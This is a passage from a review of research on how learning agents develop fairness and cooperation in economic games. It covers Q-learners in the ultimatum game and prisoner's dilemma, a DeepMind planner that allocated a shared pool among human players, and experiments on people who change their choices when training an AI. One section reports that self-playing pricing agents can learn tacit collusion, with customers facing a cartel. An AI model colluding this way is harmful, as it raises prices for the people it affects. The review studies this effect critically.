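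A proposer doesn't keep offering half to a lenient receiver. The receiver earns 0.5 whether it is strict or lenient, so it has no immediate incentive to become strict. The proposer then learns that the receiver will accept 0.3, and the pair moves to low offers.

From there, the receiver's estimates of future earnings may lead it to try the strict threshold. Its first refusals reduce both agents' earnings. If the proposer's estimate for the low offer falls below its estimate for half, it raises the offer, both agents earn 0.5 each round, and these earnings reinforce the new choices. If the proposer keeps making the low offer, the receiver's estimate for the strict threshold falls instead, and it goes back to accepting 0.3. A pair that has reached an even split can also return to the low offer early on, when the receiver tries the lenient threshold, loses nothing by it, and the proposer then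 lowers its offer.

This contest has to happen before the estimates settle. Suppose a proposer has made low offers for so long that it values them at 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, and it values offering half at 5. With α = 0.1, it would take 16 refusals in the same situation, with no low offer accepted in between, to bring the 7 below 5. The receiver gains from refusing only if four refusals or fewer are enough. At the start, however, all estimates are random numbers between 0 and 1, so a few refusals may be enough to reverse their order.

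A proposer with a higher learning rate gives in faster because it forgets past outcomes more quickly. Zheng and colleagues derive the learning rate at which a single refusal makes the two estimates equal: 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5δ), or 0.8 when δ = 0.9. But a proposer that gives in after one refusal forgets that refusal just as quickly. In the simulations with α = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, pairs kept switching between low offers and offers of half instead of settling.

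The team also put 50 agents on a ring, where each plays with its two neighbours. In the long run, more than 80% of choices were fair, much as with two players. This is a weaker test than it may seem, because each agent keeps separate tables for each neighbour and can't use what it learns from one with the other.

### Agents that also want equal shares

These agents are rewarded only for the money they earn. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, also rewarded them for fairness. Each agent keeps a payoff table and a fairness table, and chooses by a weighted average of the two. The fairness table records a bonus whenever both players earn the same. With no weight on fairness, about 85% of choices are fair. As the weight rises, proposers come to offer half almost always.

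Receivers behave less predictably. With a bonus of 0.2, they are mostly strict when fairness has a weight of 0.2, mostly lenient at 0.5, and mostly strict again at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues interpret the leniency at 0.5 as forgiveness towards a fair proposer who occasionally makes a low offer by accident.

The definition of fairness can explain the pattern without forgiveness. Once proposers offer half, a receiver's threshold matters only when a random low offer arrives. Accepting it brings 0.3 in money and no bonus. Refusing it leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal and earns the bonus. Leaving later rounds aside, accepting is worth 0.3 × (1 − weight) and refusing is worth 0.2 × weight, so refusing is worth more when the weight is above 0.6. That value lies between the weights in the lenient case and the second strict one. The strictest receivers in this model may therefore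 be strict because they earn the fairness bonus when both players get nothing.

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the proposer sees, a change that matters more for the claim that learning produces fairness. The new proposer aimed only to earn money and remembered only its own last offer. Fairness vanished when the receiver also aimed only to earn money. It returned when the receiver put enough weight on equal shares, even though the proposer still put no weight on them.

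After the change, the proposer could no longer see the receiver's exact threshold or whether the receiver had accepted. A real proposer sees whether the receiver accepts, but not the threshold. Neither version of the model covers that case, so we don't know whether money-minded agents would learn to be fair with the information real bargainers have.

### Why the future has to count

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out conditions for cooperation without relying on long simulations. In their game, each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. If each action in a cooperative strategy earns the learner more in the long run than the alternative would, Q-learning agents that are already close to the strategy will stay with it.

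One strategy that passes is "win-stay, lose-shift". A player cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects if they made different ones. Two such players earn b − c each in every round. If one of them defects once, it gets b in that round. In the next round both defect and earn nothing, and after that they cooperate again. Over those two rounds, cooperating is worth (b − c)(1 + δ) and defecting is worth b, so cooperation lasts if

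δ > c / (b − c).

With c = 1 and b = 5, δ has to exceed 0.25. With b = 2 it would have to exceed 1, so the strategy can't be stable. A harsher strategy, which never cooperates again after a defection, needs only δ > c/b, but an accidental defection can end cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, is not stable. A learner facing it does better by always cooperating if δ is above c/b, and by always defecting if δ is below c/b.

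Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that agents that start out always defecting can learn to cooperate if their initial estimates of the value of cooperating are high enough. They studied self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself, and here both copies share one Q-table. The agents first learn to cooperate after mutual defection and then reach win-stay, lose-shift. The required δ is the same as in the condition above.

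Geng and colleagues also find that random variation helps agents escape mutual defection. An agent that updates after a small batch of rounds gets noisier estimates, and the noise occasionally leads it to cooperate for long enough to learn that cooperation brings higher rewards.

If players meet only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Agents that start with high value estimates may still appear to cooperate, but only because they explore too little to learn that defecting earns a higher reward. Reputation can sustain cooperation without a permanent partner. If players see a stranger's reputation with probability q, and a good reputation depends on having cooperated, the condition for cooperation becomes δ × q > c/b. With c = 1, b = 5 and q = 0.5, δ must exceed 0.4.

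### Learning from several neighbours

In a few of these models, agents come closer to adjusting to a population. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, put 2,500 agents on a grid to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent based its choice on how many of its neighbours had cooperated, which is a population state on a very small scale. Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours and fell with more. With twelve, the agents had to learn about thirteen situations, many of which rarely occurred, and they kept switching between cooperating and defecting. When δ was 0.7 or lower, cooperation was negligible for any number of neighbours.

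Ku and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information is best. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because every extra neighbour is also an extra partner. An agent with twelve neighbours has less influence on what any of them earns, and so less reason to cooperate in the hope of a return. Geng and colleagues find that group size limits cooperation in a similar way in a public goods game, where contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in good times and by 1.2 after people have failed to contribute. Full cooperation in that game is stable only in groups of four or fewer, even for very patient agents. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of partners fixed and changing only how many of them the agent can see.

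Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, mixed learners with players who cooperate if enough of their four neighbours do. Learners on their own cooperated about 47% of the time. Players who required few cooperating neighbours raised overall cooperation, but when they required at most one, the learners around them defected more than before. When these players required three and were a minority, the learners cooperated more, apparently because they had learned that doing so kept their neighbours cooperating. Cooperation was highest when about 30% of the population required three cooperating neighbours. With many more such players, the learners couldn't meet the requirement, and cooperation fell.

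This fits the results for strict receivers and generous proposers in the imitation models. A learner takes advantage of partners who demand nothing and accommodates partners whose demands it can meet.

### Learning in games with movement

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced tables of choices with small video games, where cooperating or defecting takes a whole series of moves. They trained neural networks to play with a form of Q-learning. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. After 40 million training steps, they fired more often where apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together. In both games, agents with a higher δ defected more, the opposite of the result in the ultimatum game. In Gathering, this is probably because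 attacking a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later. Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game also gives something up now for a later gain, but it leads to fairness. Later researchers tested both learning agents and people in Cleanup, a public goods game in the same style. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Cleanup poses a social dilemma for human players, as it had for learning agents in 2018.

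### Does learning alone explain fairness?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the wish to maximise one's own long-run earnings is enough to explain fair behaviour, without reputation, empathy or other outside causes. Their simulations show that it can be enough, but not whether it explains why people are fair.

The most obvious difficulty is how long the agents take to learn. They need some 60,000 rounds just to stop making offers that fail. A person playing one round a minute without sleeping would take about six weeks to play that many, and 190 years to play 100 million. Yet people make fair offers even in experiments that last a single round. They may plausibly have learned to do so over a lifetime of dealings outside the laboratory, but then the model has to describe those dealings, which are not millions of identical rounds with one partner.

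Fairness here depends largely on the agents keeping the same partner. A receiver who refuses 0.3 benefits from the better offer that follows because the same proposer makes it. If receivers met a new proposer each time, the better offer would go to somebody else, and refusing would again be a contribution to a public good. Repetition can also produce fairness without Q-learning, as Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) showed in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, using a model close to imitation dynamics. In a single round, low offers with lenient receivers are stable, but fair offers with strict receivers are not. When the same two players meet repeatedly, fairness can hold if proposers offer whatever the receiver demanded last time.

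The menu of offers may also matter. Zheng and colleagues also tried offers of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.6 stayed rare, so the agents don't simply choose the highest offer available. But every menu had only one option below half. If a menu included both 0.3 and 0.4, a receiver might settle for 0.4. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that three fixed options are a simplification and that their account needs testing in experiments with people.

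In their group's 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues write that there is still not enough direct experimental evidence that the basic principles of reinforcement learning explain human behaviour, and that other models of learning may reproduce the same patterns. They do cite one encouraging experiment, in which experienced players trusted each other much less when they knew which round would be the last. This suggests that people take the future into account, as the models require, but it doesn't show that they do so by Q-learning.

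### What carries over to AI agents

Most of these papers use Q-learning to represent people, but it is also a method for training software. Some of the objections are weaker when it describes software, because a program can easily play 100 million rounds, and two firms' programs may deal with each other for years.

Cooperation between programs can be bad for other people. If two sellers' agents cooperate, for example, their customers may face a cartel. Bertrand and colleagues treat their result as a model of price-fixing, in which cooperating means keeping prices high. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

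Self-play is also a poor test of how an agent fares with a partner that learns differently. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an opponent using a standard reinforcement-learning method soon exploited an agent trained only to cooperate. An agent that could switch between two policies did better, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it and its opponent reached the highest possible joint earnings.

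Long training becomes a problem again with human partners, because an agent that starts with random estimates would make thousands of bad offers before it learned anything useful. A company would therefore train it beforehand on simulated people or old data. Its estimates may have settled by the time it meets customers, and a few refusals from a customer would then hardly change them. Zheng and colleagues also give both players the same α and δ, whereas a company can choose its agent's settings and its customers can't.

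A commercial agent would probably also pool its experience across customers instead of keeping a separate table for each one. Refusals by many people could then change its estimates quickly, but each customer would still have little reason to refuse.

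## A trained allocator that adjusts its offers to groups of people

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent on simulated people and then tried it on paid participants (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025). The agent is a social planner, meaning it decides who gets what but doesn't play for itself.

### The game

Four people share a pool of 200 units, which the instructions described as flowers in a field. Each round, the planner divides some or all of the pool among the players. Each player returns part of their offer and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200 and can't recover once it is empty. The game lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know this. Their pay depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason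 to plan for the end.

If the planner hands out the whole pool, the players must return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%, to keep it full. They can then keep 57 flowers a round between them, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they all keep everything in the first round, they get 200 and the game ends. Yet any one player can earn more for a while by returning less than the others, so this is a social dilemma.

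Koster and colleagues compared their agent with three simple rules. All three start with equal offers and then use the formula

offer = w × pool / 4 + (1 − w) × pool × (the player's share of the last round's returns).

With w = 1 everybody gets an equal share, with w = 0 offers are proportional to what people returned, and w = 0.5 mixes the two. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), shows a round in which each player gets 50 flowers. Two players return nothing, one returns 14 and one returns 28, and the 42 returned flowers grow to 58.8. The table shows what each player would be offered next under each rule.

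| Player returned | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

As long as the pool isn't full, each returned flower adds 1.4 flowers to it. Under the equal rule, the player who returned the flower gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.35. Under the mixed rule, the player gets back about 0.88 in the next round, which is still less than the flower they returned. Under the proportional rule, the player gets back all 1.4, so the shared pool in effect becomes four private accounts.

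This removes the incentive to free-ride, but it punishes lapses harshly. A player who returns nothing once gets no offer in the next round, so they have nothing to return and never get another offer. If a player returns half of every offer, their offers shrink by 30% a round and fall below one flower after eleven rounds. Players can return only whole flowers, so that player is then permanently excluded too.

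### Training against imitated people

The team first collected 303 games in which people played under random splits or various mixtures of the equal and proportional rules. They trained a prototype planner on these games, then collected another 234 games in which people played with the prototype.

Next, they trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network used the current offers, everyone's returns in the last round and the size of the pool to predict what share of their offer a particular player would return. The networks had memory, so their predictions could also depend on earlier rounds.

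The team then trained the planner on groups of four imitated players. It received the last offers, the last returns and the pool size, and had a memory of the game so far. It chose what share of the pool to offer each player and what share to hold back. Its reward was the total the players kept over 40 rounds, with nothing extra for equality. Finally, the team had the trained planner make offers to new groups of people.

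The method came from *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), which studied a simpler game. Four people played a public goods game in which some received more coins than others, and an agent decided how to divide the common pot. The researchers trained the agent to win the votes of models that imitated human players. When real players voted, the agent won 66% of the votes against equal division, 61% against division in proportion to contributions, and 62% against people trained and paid to divide the pot. It rewarded players according to the share of their own coins that they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

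That study also tested whether it helped to train the agent with simulated players that imitated people. For comparison, the team trained another agent with simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings. When players started with unequal sums, this second agent favoured the three poorer ones, who had most of the votes. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57% of participants preferred the agent trained with imitations of people, but neither agent was clearly preferred when everyone started with the same sum.

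In the 2022 game, the agent divided the whole pot every round, so it never had to decide how much to risk giving to people who might not return it. In the newer game, a bad round leaves less for everyone in the next.

### What happened with real groups

In the first test, 160 groups played, 40 under each rule and 40 with the trained agent. The table below includes the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. In a group of four, it ranges from 0, when everyone has earned the same, to 0.75, when one player has earned everything.

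| Planner | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four still playing | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained agent | 65% | 35% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

It is unclear how many of the agent's 40 games still had all four players playing. Koster and colleagues write that 65% of the games (26) lasted and that all four were still playing in 55% "of these", which would be about 14 games. But 55% of 26 isn't a whole number, while 55% of 40 is exactly 22, so they may have meant 55% of all games.

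Players earned about 150% more in total with the agent than under the proportional rule, the best of the three simple rules, even though the pool lasted about as long under both. The difference probably comes from how many players remained. Under the proportional rule, often only one did, and in simulations such lone players returned more than they needed to. The extra growth was lost because the pool was already full.

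Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because most of those groups ran out of flowers and everybody ended up with little. Among the agent's games that lasted, however, groups that earned more also shared their earnings more equally, while under the proportional rule richer groups were less equal. Still, about a third of the agent's games ended early, and it did not keep significantly more players in the game than the mixed rule did.

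### What the agent had learned

The agent's offers were more equal when the pool was fuller. To check that the pool size itself caused this, the team gave the agent false readings of it in simulated games. The agent divided the flowers much as the proportional rule would when the reading was 90% too low, and more equally when the reading was too high.

The allocator also excluded players who returned nothing. Exclusion was permanent under the proportional rule, but the allocator usually ended it after about one to five rounds with a generous offer, which let the players start returning flowers again.

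Koster and colleagues argue that the generous offers encouraged people to cooperate. The agent's offers were more closely related to what a player returned in the same round than to what the player had returned before. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody can return more than they receive, so larger offers would tend to go with larger returns anyway. The group results are more convincing. Compared with the proportional rule, more players stayed in the game and the group earned more.

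### A simple rule that works almost as well

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people it affects. The team therefore looked for a simple rule that behaved similarly, and let the weight on equal shares depend on the pool size R:

w = (R/200)^k.

They tried many values of k on the imitated players, who earned the most when k was 22. With such a high power, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

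| Pool size | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

Suppose the pool is full and each player gets 50 flowers. Three players return 36 each and the fourth returns nothing. The pool falls to 151, and the fourth player's next offer is less than a tenth of a flower. If the other three now return 45 each, the pool rises to 189 and the fourth player's offer rises to nearly 14. So how long the fourth player is excluded depends on how quickly the others refill the pool, and the fourth player can't do anything to shorten it.

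The high power matters because an excluded player needs a large enough offer to take part again. Under this rule, someone who returned nothing is offered a whole flower only when the pool is above about 169. With a lower power, players would come back sooner, but with so little that they could hardly contribute.

The rule also changes what people gain by returning flowers. If all four return about the same amount, an extra returned flower brings the player 1.4 − 1.05w flowers in the next round, which is more than one when the pool is below about 191. Above that, people gain in the short run by free-riding, but if they do, the pool shrinks and the proportional part of the rule gets more weight again.

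In a second test, with 40 groups for each planner, people earned similar amounts under the simple rule and the agent, and more under both than under the proportional rule. Inequality was lowest under the simple rule. The team then used 990 human games to train new imitated players and a new agent. In a third test, with 80 groups for each planner, people earned more under the new agent than under the simple rule, but inequality was again higher.

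Players nevertheless rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the agent, and they were keener to play with it again. Separate groups rated the rule and the agent, each after playing with it, so nobody chose between the two. The instructions also explained how the simple rule worked, but told players only that the agent aimed to make them all as much money as possible. The simple rule may therefore have been rated higher partly because players had been told more about it.

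The agent's conduct may also have contributed. According to the supplement to the 2024 version, the trained agents, unlike the simple rule, excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Excluding them may have increased total earnings, but it would be hard to explain to those players.

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a simple rule could replace a trained planner in a different kind of game. Groups of 16 people played a game in which cooperating cost a player 0.05 for each neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A trained agent recommended which links between players to make or break, and players could refuse. About 70% cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had risen to 77.7% in groups with the agent and fallen to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed.

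The agent tended to place defectors in small neighbourhoods made up mostly of cooperators, rather than isolating them. McKee and colleagues then wrote a rule that used only the players' last choices and the round number. The rule recommended breaking links between cooperators and defectors 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. The rule raised cooperation about as much as the agent had. Defectors still earned more on average than cooperators, so short-term earnings alone can't explain why people cooperated.

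### People learned while the agent stayed the same

In their last experiment, Koster and colleagues had 80 new groups play three games in a row, half with the retrained agent and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The researchers also told the groups under the proportional rule that the pool would last if everybody kept 29% of each offer.

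The groups with the agent earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell despite the extra explanation, so practice with the game alone doesn't explain the improvement. People seem to have learned how to do well with this particular agent, though they may also have learned to trust one another, since the groups stayed together.

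The team froze the agent's policy after training, so the agent did not learn during these games. Its offers still responded to the state of the group and the history of the game, but the same sequence of offers, returns and pool sizes would always have led to the same next offer.

The agent changed only between experiments. After people played with the first agent and the simple rule, the team trained new imitations partly on those games, then trained a new agent on those imitations. This is a slow and incomplete form of mutual adaptation, because each experiment used new participants, who hadn't been influenced by the previous agent. In a real service, many customers would stay from one version to the next.

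It is hard to tell how much the retraining helped. The first agent did about as well as the simple rule and the second did better, but the second comparison had twice as many groups, so it could detect a smaller difference. The second agent also had a larger memory. Testing the two agents directly against each other with real people would have settled this.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same group, explains why a single round of training is unlikely to be enough. Training a good planner requires models that imitate people well, but people may behave differently once they have a good planner, and the old data can't show how. The group therefore alternates between collecting data from new games and retraining. In one version for the 2022 game, they began with a planner that divided the pot at random. After about seven cycles, people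 preferred the resulting planner to strong rules designed by researchers.

Retraining the planner more often doesn't necessarily help. If the planner and the people change at similar speeds, the planner is always fitted to how people used to behave. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a solution in which simulated players adapt quickly to each policy, while the policy changes slowly over many batches of players. The planner can then learn what a policy leads to once people are used to it, not just how they first react.

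### From one pool to a network

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, June 2026) extended the idea from four people with one pool to networks of 50 simulated players. Each player has a pool that they share with their neighbours, so a player with many links belongs to many pools. Players either contribute or don't, and they copy neighbours who earn more, using the same formula as the earlier imitation models with β = 1. A player with too few resources can't contribute.

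Equal division again destroyed cooperation. Proportional division kept about half of the players contributing, but the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. In networks where a few players had most of the links, a trained planner brought cooperation close to 100% and the Gini coefficient down to about 0.3 within 200 steps.

The planner relied heavily on guidance during training. Without it, average cooperation was 5%. When the planner began by imitating the equal and proportional rules, cooperation reached 61%, and when the team added a version of the (R/200)^k rule, it reached 94%. The imitation stopped halfway through training, so the final planner wasn't simply a copy of these rules, but it hardly rediscovered the principle independently.

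Oin and colleagues also distilled their planner into simple rules. In networks where everyone had the same number of links, one rule gave equal shares a weight of 40% when the members of a pool were poorest, and 12% or less otherwise. Koster's rule does nearly the opposite, giving almost no weight to equal shares when the pool is low. However, Koster's rule depends on what is left to share, while this one depends on what people own. The network players also need some resources before they can contribute, so helping the poorest lets them keep contributing. The 40% is only approximate, because the simplified rule matched the trained planner least well in the cases where that weight applies. Still, the result suggests that "share equally when times are good" isn't a general principle.

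Another distilled rule also depended on how many links a player had. For players with only two links, it sometimes left almost half of the pool with the player at its centre. For players with three to six links, it divided the pool almost entirely by contribution, and for the best-connected players, equal shares received at most about a third of the weight. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, the trained planner's results got worse in two of the four kinds of network, while the distilled rule kept cooperation high in all four.

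It did not make players' payoffs equal, and no rule that divides each pool equally could do so in this game. If everybody contributes and the pools are full, each member gets 50 from each pool. A player with two links belongs to three pools and gets 150 a step, while a player with 19 links gets 1,000. In the most unequal networks, these differences in links alone produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.28, the same figure that the distilled rule produced.

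No people took part in this study. The simulated players only copied others who earned more, whereas McKee and colleagues found that real people kept cooperating even though defectors earned more. So we don't know whether the network rules would work with human groups.

### A planner with no stake of its own

The planner in Koster's game keeps nothing for itself, unlike a proposer in the ultimatum game. It can hold flowers back, but this increases its reward only if the players earn more later. The social dilemma is between the four people and does not include the planner, whose reward measures how well they do as a group.

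The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent with interests of its own would learn to treat people well. The planner had to learn how to help the group, and it learned that brief exclusion followed by a generous offer worked better than permanent exclusion. An agent that earned money from the game might learn a different policy, though a platform that took a fixed percentage of what its users kept would have the same goal as the planner. But a lender that earned money on whatever people paid back would want them to return as much as possible, while returns serve the planner's goal only by letting people keep more in later rounds.

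Even when an agent has no stake in the outcome, someone has to choose how to measure welfare. The 2025 study used total earnings, so a flower was worth the same whether it went to the richest player or the poorest. When the team also rewarded the agent for equality in simulations, total earnings fell. The 2022 study used votes. The two measures can favor different rules, since people in the 2025 game gave better ratings to a rule that earned them less.

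The players also had very little power over the planner. They couldn't talk to each other, vote or appeal an exclusion, and their only way to object was to return less, which hurt the other players too. Koster and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their results did not support "AI government", and that elected people should still decide which policies to carry out. The simple rule from the later study makes that easier, because a person could apply it with a calculator.

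## People who know that their refusals train the AI

Koster and colleagues trained their second planner partly on games that people had played with the first. People who know that a machine will learn from their choices may choose differently to teach it something. Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, explained in GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* that she swipes quickly past some social media videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool have tested whether receivers in the ultimatum game behave differently when they believe that an AI will learn from their answers.

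### More refusals of unfair offers

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played 24 rounds online, in each of which they could accept or refuse a share of $10. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. These participants saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The control group was not told about training.

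People who thought they were training an AI refused more unfair offers than the other group did, and about as many fair ones. Treiman and colleagues show the rates only in a graph, but their test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers. If we picked one person at random from each group, there would be a roughly 60% chance that the one who thought they were training an AI had refused unfair offers more often. If the groups did not differ, that chance would be 50%.

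A second experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would meet. This time the difference from the control group was larger, at about 0.6 standard deviations for people who would meet the AI themselves and 0.7 for those who wouldn't. These two groups did not differ statistically significantly from each other. Both also refused more offers of $4 than the control group did, although the researchers had counted $4 as fair.

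It made no difference whether an offer came from the AI or from a person. That makes sense if people wanted to teach the AI, since they saw the reminder about training in both cases. But it also means people became stricter with each other because the AI was learning from them.

The team later published five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their behaviour to train the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers also removed the webcam icon in case people were only reacting to feeling watched, and the effect remained. Some of the more detailed analyses gave inconsistent results across the experiments, according to Kuznetsova's translated press report, *Game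 theory as a way to control AI*. The samples may have been too small to detect subtle effects.

### What a refusal costs and what it could earn

A receiver who thinks ahead gives up the current offer in the hope of better ones later. If every round pays out in full, refusing is worthwhile when

rise in each later offer × number of later rounds > the offer refused.

Refusing $2 therefore pays if it raises each of the next ten offers by more than 20 cents.

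The real stakes in the 2023 experiments were much smaller than $10 a round. Participants received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, and the researchers promised 15% in the follow-up session. Suppose that one random round also decides the follow-up bonus. Someone who accepts every offer in the first session earns $3.50 a round on average, for an expected bonus of 17.5 cents. Someone who refuses all the unfair offers averages $2.50, for an expected bonus of 12.5 cents, so teaching the AI costs 5 cents. Each extra dollar per round in the follow-up adds 15 cents to the expected bonus, so the participant comes out ahead if the refusals raise average earnings there by more than 33 cents a round. An AI that learns to offer $4 instead of $3 would raise them by $1.

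Self-interest could therefore explain why people refused more when they expected to meet the AI. It can't explain the refusals of people who would never meet it, because they paid the same 5 cents and got nothing back, so anyone purely selfish in that group should have behaved like the control group. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a gap of up to about 0.3 standard deviations between those who would meet the AI and those who wouldn't. Self-interest may have added to the refusals, but most people probably had another reason.

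The size of the offers people refused is also evidence against self-interest as their motive. A selfish person training the AI would have no reason to settle for half, and might refuse $5 to get $6 next time. In the second experiment, people who were training the AI refused more offers of up to $4, but not more offers of $5 or $6.

Someone who cares about strangers could still find it worthwhile to teach the AI by refusing. In the illustration, if one stranger meets the AI and gets an extra dollar a round, the stranger gains 15 cents. Refusing is then worth at least 5 cents to anyone who cares about the stranger's money at least a third as much as their own. If the AI goes on to meet thousands of people, caring very little about each of them is enough to make refusing worthwhile.

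The calculation also assumes that the AI learns from only one person. If it learns equally from a hundred, each person's refusals have about a hundredth of the effect. One person's refusals would then earn back their cost only if everybody's refusals together raised offers by $33 a round, which is impossible when there is only $10 to split. Teaching a shared AI is therefore a contribution to a public good, like being strict in a large population. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, so we don't know how much influence participants thought they had.

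### Refusals that help nobody

A wish to help strangers fits these results better than self-interest does, but it does not easily explain two others. TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the research, describes a version of the study in which no participant would meet the trained AI. People refused unfair offers at a similar rate, although there was no future receiver to help. The 2023 paper had raised the possibility that people train the AI for others because they expect others to return the favour, and this result makes that less likely too.

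The other difficulty is that people who had trained an AI still refused unfair offers more often after the training had ended. They came back two or three days later and played again, and the researchers told them that they were no longer training an AI. Kuznetsova reports that the effect persisted in two of the three experiments with a follow-up. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. But a session of about five minutes is a short time to form one, and people may simply have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

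*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) put self-interest in conflict with fairness. Participants still received offers, but their responses now trained an AI receiver, which would later answer proposals made by them or by other participants. Those who would later make proposals to the AI had two selfish reasons to accept low offers. They would get the money now, and the AI would learn to accept very little from them later. Across three experiments, people refused unfair offers anyway.

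Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* cites earlier experiments that also link refusals to emotion. In those experiments, sadness made people refuse more unfair offers, while instructions to rethink their emotions, or a benzodiazepine (a sedative), made them accept more.

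The 2025 result is good evidence that people weren't acting out of calculated self-interest, but weaker evidence that they were acting on intuition. Someone who had thought carefully about fairness would also have refused, because an AI receiver that turns down low offers forces proposers to make better ones. In the earlier experiments, the researchers didn't ask people about their motives, and Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

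### When people train an AI to be selfish

An older experiment suggests that people don't always try to teach a machine to be fair. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) used dictator games, in which one person chooses how to split money and the other can't refuse. Each of 161 dictators made 30 choices between two splits. An algorithm then learned from those choices and made a 31st, which also paid real money. In some conditions, the algorithm also used those choices to decide for a future pair of participants. The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish split when it left the other person worse off.

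| What the algorithm's decisions affected | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| The current pair | 66% |
| The current pair and a future pair | 68% |
| The same, and the dictator also gets half of the future dictator's payoff | 73% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of half the future receiver's payoff instead | 48% |
| The current pair, with a 50% chance that the two payoffs are swapped | 58% |

Telling dictators that their choices would affect strangers had no measurable effect on what they chose. They became clearly less selfish when the algorithm would decide for a future pair and they might get the receiver's share themselves. Klockmann and colleagues point out that the selfish choice still earned dictators more on average, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the change.

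Dictators in every condition knew that they were training an algorithm, so the experiment can't show how training one affects their choices. With only 30 to 34 dictators per condition, it could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the contrast with the ultimatum game is plausible. A receiver who is offered $2 out of $10 can easily imagine the next person being treated just as unfairly, but a dictator benefits from an unfair split and seems to need a reason to imagine the receiver's position. People may be more willing to teach an AI fairness when its unfairness would hurt people in their own position.

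### What a learning proposer would learn

Treiman and colleagues show that when people know their choices train an AI, those choices are not a safe guide to what they want, although developers often treat them as a neutral record. People set their acceptance thresholds partly to influence what an AI proposer learns, so it may learn to expect stricter people than it will later meet.

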